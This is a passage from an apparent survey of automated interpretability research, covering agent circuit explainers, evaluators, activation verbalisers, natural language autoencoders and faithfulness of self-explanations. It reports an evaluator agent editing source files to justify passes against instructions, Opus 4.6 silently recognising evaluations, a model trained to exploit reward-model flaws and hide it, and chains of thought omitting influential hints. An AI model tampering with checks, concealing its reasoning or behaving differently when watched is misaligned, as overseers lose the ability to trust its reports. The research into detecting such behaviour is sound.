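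The lack of any real decline up to 0.7 is harder to interpret. The agent could have filled in from memory what the noise hid, but the true pattern could also have remained visible. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary". At α = 0.6, the real result contributes 0.32 at "Mary", while the shuffled copy may put 0.48 on some other token. Someone who saw only this prompt would pick the wrong token. But over ten prompts, the smaller peak always falls on the person receiving something, and if each result gets a new shuffle, the larger peak moves around at random, so a careful reader could still find the rule. At α = 0.8, the two peaks are 0.16 and 0.64, and the rule is much harder to see.

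A more direct test of memory would be to shuffle the attention heads within each layer, moving each head's weights with it. The order of the heads, like the order of hidden units, doesn't affect what the network computes. An agent that remembered head 9 in layer 9 as a name mover would then label the wrong head. The test would not detect an agent that remembered only the list of roles and used experiments to match them to heads.

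### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. For each pair of heads, they swap the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and separately swap the value and output weights, which determine what it writes to the residual stream.

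Each exchange may change the model's probabilities for the next token from P to Q. A standard measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two exchanges:

distance = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_VO)

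Haklay and colleagues measured these distances on 40 examples per task and used them to score the groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all the heads in each circuit, with the agent's and one-shot scores averaged over repeated runs.

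| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always score higher than the random ones, so human researchers found some structure in these circuits, even if some of their labels are doubtful. Both automated systems also score higher than random grouping but usually lower than the published groups, with the largest gap in entity tracking. In every circuit except Pythia's, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones.

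Results vary a lot between runs, so the score could help researchers choose a good run without knowing the answer. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published grouping's 0.16. That does not make it a better account of the circuit, because it is the highest-scoring of many noisy attempts.

The test covers only attention heads, and it doesn't measure whether the explanations are correct. If someone swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the induction heads, every explanation would be wrong, but the silhouette scores would stay the same. The distances can also be misleading. Two heads may seem alike because neither has much effect on these prompts. Heads that do the same job in different layers may seem different because each has learned to read the residual stream as it is at its own layer. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and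 don't claim it solves the other problems.

### Circuits built from known programs

Testing agents on networks built to contain known circuits avoids relying on human labels that may be wrong or papers the agent may have memorised. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues use 84 such circuits from a collection called InterpBench. To make each network, a compiler turns a short program into a transformer, and further training gives a network with more natural weights whose components still do the same jobs.

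One of these networks takes a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "x a x b", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The program fixes these roles, so the right explanation doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an experiment.

The agent, called HyVE, studies one component at a time and writes its own code for the tests. At the end, it gives each component one of five role tags and describes what each component does and what the whole circuit computes.

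| Score, in per cent | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Quality of description | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Correct overall task | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without error | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

These scores show that a small set of categories can make an explainer look more accurate than it is. Qwen chose the right tag for two thirds of the components, but its descriptions earned only a quarter of the available marks. An agent that always chose the tag "mapper" would be right 44 per cent of the time, because 72 of the 163 components have that tag.

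A high score on the overall task also doesn't prove that the agent learned anything from the components. The agent sees five examples of inputs and outputs, so it can sometimes work out the task from those alone, as it would solve an ordinary abstract puzzle.

According to Khan and colleagues, the stronger models usually started with hypotheses that fitted their observations, and went wrong more often in testing hypotheses than in forming them. They planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or left hypotheses unresolved. This weakens the argument from skill, which assumes that explanations are much easier to check than to find.

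The circuits are also small, averaging about two components, so Khan and colleagues tested the agents on a 10-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. But this circuit comes from a published paper, so the agents may already have known something about it.

### Checking how a result came about

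Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, evaluate the whole piece of research. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code and reads the plan, code, data and report of an interpretability project. It then works through a checklist covering three questions:

- Coherence: does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a new session without access to the report get the same results?
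- Generalisation: does the finding hold for another model or for new data?

They tried it on 30 projects. A research agent had produced 20 of them, ten by repeating published work and ten by pursuing open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. People had written the remaining ten.

In one project on the IOI circuit, the agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But the circuit it had found retained −4.2 per cent of the original model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. If so, grading the report against the published answer would have given credit to a claim that the agent's own experiment contradicted.

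Another project reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's predictions and the model's. The repeat run got 0.72, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples. The report didn't mention this, so readers could not have known about the mistake, which happened to make the result look worse.

More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check. But one missing package or one piece of repeated code is enough to fail a check, so a project can fail and still have reached the right conclusion.

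Human evaluators using the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent on over 80 per cent of the items. The system found 67 of the 87 problems the human evaluators had identified, and 51 that they had missed. People took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took less than half an hour, or about an hour for human-written projects. When Bai and colleagues gave the system only the report, or let it read the code but not run it, its agreement with people fell to about 45 per cent on average.

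The 51 additional problems are less certain than the rest. Only three people did the human evaluation, all of them co-authors of the paper, and a single person assessed each project. MechEvalAgent ran three times and marked an item as passed only if all three runs agreed. This catches more mistakes but also raises more false alarms. If each run had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a sound item, the chance that at least one did so would be

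1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

The co-authors rated the system's assessments at over 4.7 out of 5, but ratings from independent reviewers would have been more convincing. People also found 20 problems that the system missed. For instance, one report claimed that a neuron had a certain effect across several tasks, but the figure it gave for that effect came from translation alone.

An evaluator can also cheat or make the mistakes it is supposed to catch. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes changed the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and had a separate agent check the repeated experiments. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an earlier version, Chenhao Tan (2025) said, as Goodfire does, that reviewing the agents' work is the bottleneck. He added that he and his colleagues did not yet know how to evaluate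 the evaluator.

Successfully repeating an experiment shows that the numbers are stable, but not that the explanation is correct. A well-documented project could reproduce perfectly and still confuse a head that carries the rule with one that carries the next variable. The checks for generalisation come closer to testing the explanation, but they are quite lenient, because a finding needs to hold in only one new example and the evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

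### Predicting what the model will do

Predicting a model's behaviour on unseen inputs would be a stricter test, and it wouldn't require knowing the true mechanism in advance. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition of this kind using mathematical olympiad problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change.

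For one problem about a triangle, the organisers replaced the lengths of the sides with variables and wrote a short program that computes the answer, so they can generate many versions with known answers. Other changes rename things, add irrelevant information or introduce typing errors. Some of these changes make even strong models less accurate. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 per cent after rephrasing, and on another, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60 to 30 per cent.

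The correct label for a model M, a problem X and a type of change Δ is

label = 0 if M answers most of the changed versions of X wrongly, and 1 otherwise

The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and keep 30 unpublished ones for the final test. With eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Because the test problems are private, an entry can't succeed by remembering them.

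Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters. A classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58 per cent of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The results varied by 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so it isn't clear that the second method is better.

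The competition therefore tests predictions but not explanations. An entry returns only a 0 or a 1, and the rules allow it to use token probabilities and other statistics that reveal nothing about the mechanism. It also receives the type of change made to the problem. If nearly every model fails when a problem loses a necessary condition, an entry can use that pattern without examining any model's reasoning. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes a version in which entrants identify the robust model in a pair, but that version doesn't score explanations either. The organisers plan to present the results at a workshop in December 2026.

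To test an explanation, someone would have to make the prediction depend on it. An explainer could study the target on one set of inputs and write down how it works. A separate model would then use this account to predict the target's answers on other inputs. The useful quantity is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction is necessary because a capable predictor may do well without any help, just as Claude could guess how entity tracking works. The test should also include interventions, since two different mechanisms can give the same answers until someone intervenes on them.

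In the ABA task, for example, the predictor might have to say which token the target will produce when the outputs of certain heads are replaced with their outputs from a prompt that follows a different rule. The tokens are random, so the predictor could not recall a published answer. An explanation like "these heads process abstract patterns" would not help the predictor choose between the tokens, even if it closely matched a paper's description.

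## Can a model be trained to put activations into words?

The explainers described so far study a network by choosing inputs and measuring what happens. An activation verbaliser instead reads an activation directly. According to the argument from access, a copy of the model should be able to do this well, because its later layers already use what the activation contains. But the copy has been trained only to continue text, so it is difficult to get it to describe that content.

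### Moving an activation into another prompt

The simplest method needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run a model on one prompt, save an activation, and insert it into a second prompt that asks about its content. *SelfIE* (2024) introduced much the same technique at about the same time. If h is the saved activation, the second run makes the replacement

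activation at position i\* in layer ℓ\* ← f(h)

where f usually leaves h unchanged. Everything after layer ℓ\* proceeds normally, and the text the model then writes is the reading.

One of their prompts lists a few subjects with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, "x". The team ran Vicuna-13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the activations at the last word from successive layers, and put each in place of the "x". With the activation from layer 1 or 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". With the layer 5 activation, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with the layer 6 activation, it described Diana herself. The model seems to assemble the name gradually over its first few layers.

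Other prompts are designed to extract a single fact. For example, the team inserted the activation of "States", from a passage that mentions the United States, at the x in "The largest city in x". They compared this method with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the activation, on 12 tasks with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Patchscopes did significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one. It named a company's chief executive 48 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for the probe. The comparison favours Patchscopes, though, because half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe, and a reading counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one choice of ℓ\*.

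It is also unclear where the answer comes from. The activation might contain "New York City", or it might contain only "United States" and the second run might supply the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the replacement can add information. This is a serious problem for studying reasoning, because the method can't distinguish a step the model has already taken from one it could easily take next.

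A further experiment used questions such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. Vicuna-13B could supply both facts needed for each of 46 such questions when asked separately, but it answered only 20 per cent of the full questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 50 per cent when the team moved the activation that should represent Microsoft to the place where the question about the chief executive needs the company's name, compared with 36 per cent when the model was asked to think step by step. The 50 per cent figure again counts a question as correct if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and the team already knew where each question divided into two. They present the result as a proof of concept. It suggests that the model sometimes has the intermediate answer, or nearly has it, and fails to use it.

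Models that haven't been trained to put activations into words do it unreliably, because they have never been given their own middle-layer activations as part of a prompt. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers averaged the activations that a small Qwen model produced for a scientific document, gave the average to the same model, and asked for the document's topic. The model replied that the document was empty. A prompt that started a scientific abstract worked somewhat better, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

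### Learning from questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of the target model to read activations. For this they needed activations whose content they knew. They put an instruction in front of an ordinary message, for example to adopt a certain personality, and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. The copy then received the target's activations and a question, and training minimised

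loss = −log p(answer | question, activations)

In part of the data, the activations come only from the text after the instruction, so the copy has to recognise the instruction by its effect on later activations. The "investigator" in Barez's plan would learn in a similar way.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used far more varied training data, with about a million examples of three kinds:

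- the LatentQA questions about hidden instructions
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive, from seven existing datasets
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations

Any text can supply examples of the last kind, because nobody has to label it.

Their oracles add the activation to the residual stream near the start of the network, at a placeholder token. If v is the activation and h the stream at that token,

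h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations from different layers, and even differences between activations, without adjustment. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

In the hardest tests, the oracle had to report information that was in a model's weights but not in its prompt. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals. Another model silently followed instructions that it received in encoded form, and the oracle's lead on that test was smaller, at 59 to 52 per cent. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that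 needs no activations, in which the target completes a user's message that begins "The secret is".

A verbaliser may only recover the words of the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test for this, which Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. Training the oracle raised its accuracy on the open models from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. On Claude Haiku 3.5, its accuracy reached 35 per cent.

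The oracle therefore recovers some information that the prompt doesn't contain, but the fine-tuned models answered more than 80 per cent of such questions when asked directly. Some of what the oracle failed to recover may have been absent from the activations at the person's name, because a model may retrieve a fact such as her favourite food only when a question requires it.

Oracles also answer when they have little information, since their training never rewarded them for expressing doubt. At least one method's results have been hard to confirm independently. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* tried to compare its method with LatentQA but could not get LatentQA's released code and model to work as reported.

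### Translating an activation into text and back

Training on questions covers only what researchers thought to ask and could already answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that avoids both limits. It scores a description by how well another model can rebuild the original activation from it.

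A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both begin as copies of the target model. The verbaliser, a complete copy, reads a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and writes four or five short passages about the activation. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads those passages. A learned linear transformation then turns the reconstructor's final activation into an estimate of the original.

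With h for an activation, scaled to length 1, and z for a description, the two parts together minimise

L(φ, θ) = E_h E_z ‖h − AR_θ(z)‖², with z drawn from AV_φ(h)

Here AV_φ is the verbaliser with its adjustable weights φ, AR_θ is the reconstructor with weights θ, and E denotes an average. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as the correct outputs. The verbaliser needs another method, because it chooses discrete words and no gradient can pass through that choice. Reinforcement learning solves this. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, each description earns a reward based on

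r(h, z) = −‖h − AR_θ(z)‖²

and training makes the more successful descriptions more likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the writing style it started with.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

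Plain copies of the target produced nonsense at first, so the team gave both parts a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there, and trained the two parts on its answers. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while FVE rose. The reconstruction reward does not require readable English, which therefore comes from the warm start and the style penalty. The verbaliser first learned from Claude's guesses about what goes on in a language model, and the team admits that this introduces unknown biases.

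They trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, and reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether the descriptions also became more informative, they used five tests with known answers, such as classifying the original text from the description alone. Scores on all five rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, classification accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The results show that training improved the descriptions, but a model that could read the original text would probably do well on every test, so they don't show that anyone needs the descriptions for these tasks.

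Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also retrained their verbalisers to answer questions, as activation oracles do. The retrained verbalisers did better than oracles with no earlier training in reading activations, but training first on recovering the preceding tokens was often as good and took less compute. More reconstruction training did not reliably improve the results. Rewording a question could shift scores by 10 percentage points. When the team asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A verbaliser that receives no question at least cannot base an invented explanation on hints in the question.

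### Reading Claude Opus 4.6

The team used the method in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions kept referring to that language well before the reply began, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found evidence independent of the verbaliser, in training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

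They tested other descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 received the couplet about a carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Haiku 3.5, and at the end of the first line the verbaliser mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

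h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With enough strength the rabbit disappeared from the poem, but the new rhyme worked only about half the time.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. A further experiment avoids this problem. The team showed Opus 4.6 a formula that rewards even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team changed the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the model became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit did not mention any specific number. The team concludes that the description had captured what the model believed about its situation.

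Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the choice but see no reason to call that state a belief. Their weaker reading fits the evidence equally well, because a record of the task's instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, would respond to the edit in the same way.

The audit's most consequential claim is that Opus 4.6 often recognises a test without saying so. The team took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript if the description of any of them indicated awareness of being evaluated. They counted more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in its output. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 26 per cent for problems from the coding benchmark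 SWE-bench Verified and less than 1 per cent for real conversations.

The percentages mean little by themselves, because they depend on how many descriptions the team reads. If one description in a thousand gave a false alarm, independently of the others, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the rates only with each other. In their comparisons, the rate was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

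The comparisons show that the measure responds to some difference between tests and real use. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a representation of how artificial a prompt looks, or of a benchmark's format, would produce the same pattern. The team's grader accepted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, for example. Recognising a well-known benchmark's format gives a model a reason to suspect a test, but doesn't mean that it suspects one.

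An auditing benchmark with a known answer provides a firmer test. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools.

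This is a clear improvement, though most audits still failed. The team also placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA at a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When the agent could search only the earliest stage of the training data, which contained the fictitious study, it did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

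### False descriptions that reconstruct well

The objective L has no term for whether a description is true. Šekrst and Geld's central objection is that a false description can contain enough information to pick out an activation, so a successful reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. For example, a witness who says "the tall man from the bakery" may lead the police to the right person even if that man works at the butcher's next door.

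The descriptions contain many false claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. They studied claims about the text the model was reading, because they could check those. When Opus 4.6 read a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The team therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent evidence.

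The team found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, although training ought to weed them out if true claims help reconstruction more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. In descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, they found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a reader who saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

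An inaccurate description can still be informative. In one example, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser wrote that his real name was Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they convey that the text has just revealed someone's real name, and two of them share several letters with the right one. That may be enough information for the reconstructor to approximate the original activation.

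*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates whether a claim helps reconstruction from whether it is true by measuring how much reversing the claim worsens the reconstruction. Reconstruction can depend heavily on the wording of a false claim, so a claim that helps reconstruction may still mislead a reader.

The figures from Lek and colleagues probably overstate the errors in one respect. Their judge compares each claim with the text, so it would count "the user is a Russian speaker" as unsupported even if the model had represented the user that way. Auditors most want to find unspoken assumptions like this. An invented surname is more clearly an error. Claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked against a text, so their error rate is unknown.

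*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether reconstruction can separate truth from falsehood. Denamganaï ran a released reconstructor on a verbaliser's description of an activation and on descriptions of activations from other conversations, then compared each reconstruction with the real activation. The right description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. He then changed a single claim in the right description to something absent from the conversation. The original gave a closer reconstruction than the altered version only 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

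With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is barely distinguishable from chance. It also comes from a single autoencoder, and the original descriptions may have contained errors, so some trials may have compared one false claim with another. Still, a human reader is in a worse position than this reconstructor, because the reader can't compare a description with the activation.

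The descriptions work through their ordinary meaning, even when that meaning is false, so the failure does not come from a secret code between the two parts. In Denamganaï's test, having another model paraphrase the descriptions barely affected the reconstruction. The original team found the same after translating descriptions into French or shuffling their passages.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor having to commit to a single guess. If a description leaves several activations possible, and μ is their average, the smallest expected error is

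2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose the activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south", if true, rules out half the possibilities. But the average of north and south is zero, as is the average of all four, so the error is 2 with or without the description. The description therefore adds nothing to the verbaliser's reward, even though it is true, because the reward favours text that changes the average.

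Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up using the description. If the noisy copy could mean either north or east, the description "north or south" is now enough to identify north. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while confabulation grew more slowly. The reward still measures how well a description predicts an activation, so it can also reward false claims.

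### From one state to a series of steps

Even a perfectly accurate description of an activation covers only one position in one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their method can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model carries out.

A case from the Opus 4.6 audit illustrates the gap. The model had to use a calculation tool for a problem whose answer is 491. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without comment. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before the tool replied and then used its own result. The team needed an attribution graph to check this. The graph showed that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the question, and that the final answer drew on both results but more strongly on the model's own.

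The ABA pattern raises the same difficulty. At the end of the prompt, a verbaliser might write "the next item repeats the first". Even if correct, this would not show which heads compared the tokens, or whether they passed on the rule or only the next variable. Reading several layers in order would give something more like an account, perhaps "the third item matches the first", then "an A comes next", then "ks". But a sequence of states does not show that each one produced the next. For example, a verbaliser that reported only "Texas" for the question about Dallas would miss the direct path to "Austin".

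Each NLA so far also reads only one layer. The Jacobian lens can follow a concept through many layers, but it yields only lists of words. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, a LessWrong post, proposes a variant that would put into words the difference between the residual stream before and after a stack of layers. This would describe what the layers changed, which is closer to describing a step, but the post presents it as work in progress.

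Reasoning steps are easier to find in latent reasoning models, which reason at length without writing out tokens. Such a model uses its final activation directly as the next input. Each hidden step therefore has its own position, and researchers can try to read the steps in order.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two latent reasoning designs, Coconut and CODI, built on GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama. The models took six hidden steps before answering. On two sets of logic puzzles, these steps were mostly unnecessary, since the models almost always gave the same answer when they cut the reasoning short. This contradicts earlier claims that such models use the hidden steps to search many paths in parallel.

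The models did need the steps for arithmetic word problems. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference solution is

10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the model's own output matrix to convert each hidden step into its ten highest-scoring tokens, then searched these lists for the numbers in the reference solution. Every number had to appear after the numbers it was calculated from. For the Carmen problem, 30, 40 and 70 topped the lists at successive points. The search found a complete reference solution for up to 65 per cent to 93 per cent of the correctly answered problems, depending on the model. It found one less often when the answer was wrong.

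This search can only find a solution that somebody already knows. It may also find small numbers by coincidence, since it has ten candidates at every step. A second method deals with both problems by proposing a calculation from the decoded tokens, changing the prompt, and checking whether the hidden steps change accordingly. If the 30 stands for 10 × 3, for example, giving Carmen 4 crosswords should turn it into 40. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a full chain of steps this way for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is better evidence about steps than a verbaliser's description of any single state, because it includes an intervention. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, likewise conclude that latent vectors encode compressed reasoning steps, and that the early ones influence what follows particularly strongly.

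These results may not carry over to other models. The networks are tiny by current standards, and their training almost guaranteed that their hidden steps would resemble written ones. Coconut begins as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training then replaces the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time. CODI learns to match the activations of a model that reasons in words. A model that developed its own way of reasoning without such examples might take steps that do not correspond to any equation a person would write. Arithmetic also suits the method unusually well, because each intermediate result is a number that fits into a single token. Most abstract rules do not fit into one token, which limits both this method and the Jacobian lens.

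## Does a model know its own workings better than another model does?

The easiest way to find out how a model solved a problem is to ask it. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sum 36 + 59. In their attribution graph, one path made a rough estimate and led to a feature for "the sum is near 92", while another worked out the last digit and led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the two features give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, Claude wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

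Claude's reply justifies the answer well, and it describes the computation partly correctly, since the model does look up the sum of the last digits. But the graph shows no carrying step, because the model uses the rough estimate instead. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the sum as it appeared in this conversation and found the same features, so Claude had not switched to the school method in anticipation of being asked about it.

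They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. But it learned to add through small changes to its weights that nobody described in words, so nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

A chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, is a better candidate for the real reasoning, because the model reads it back and relies on it for some problems. But each token comes from a separate pass through the network, and the text doesn't record what happened in that pass. The text can also omit something that affected the answer. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but A when the prompt ends with "Hint: A". Its chain of thought may argue for A without mentioning the hint. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, cite earlier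 experiments in which models left out such hints. They also asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether its answer would change without the hint. The answer would have changed in about half of the cases, but the model said so in only 8.6 per cent.

### Explanations that help with prediction

An explanation can be wrong about the mechanism and still help a reader predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations help with such predictions for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. A second model then predicted the first one's verdict on another patient, who differed in at most two respects, once without the explanation and once with it.

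The measure is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it removes a third of the errors, so the NSG is 33 per cent.

The models' explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent across 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. The average was 6 per cent for moral dilemmas and 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion, so written reasoning is informative but incomplete.

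Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when both options killed the same number of people. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve.

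They then tested whether it mattered which model wrote the explanation. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

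A model's own explanation was always more useful than another model's, even when the other model was stronger, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The difference is small, though. Explanations by models from other families provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, although those models were explaining their own answers, not those of the model in question. Another model that had seen that model judge a hundred patients might well have done better than the model itself.

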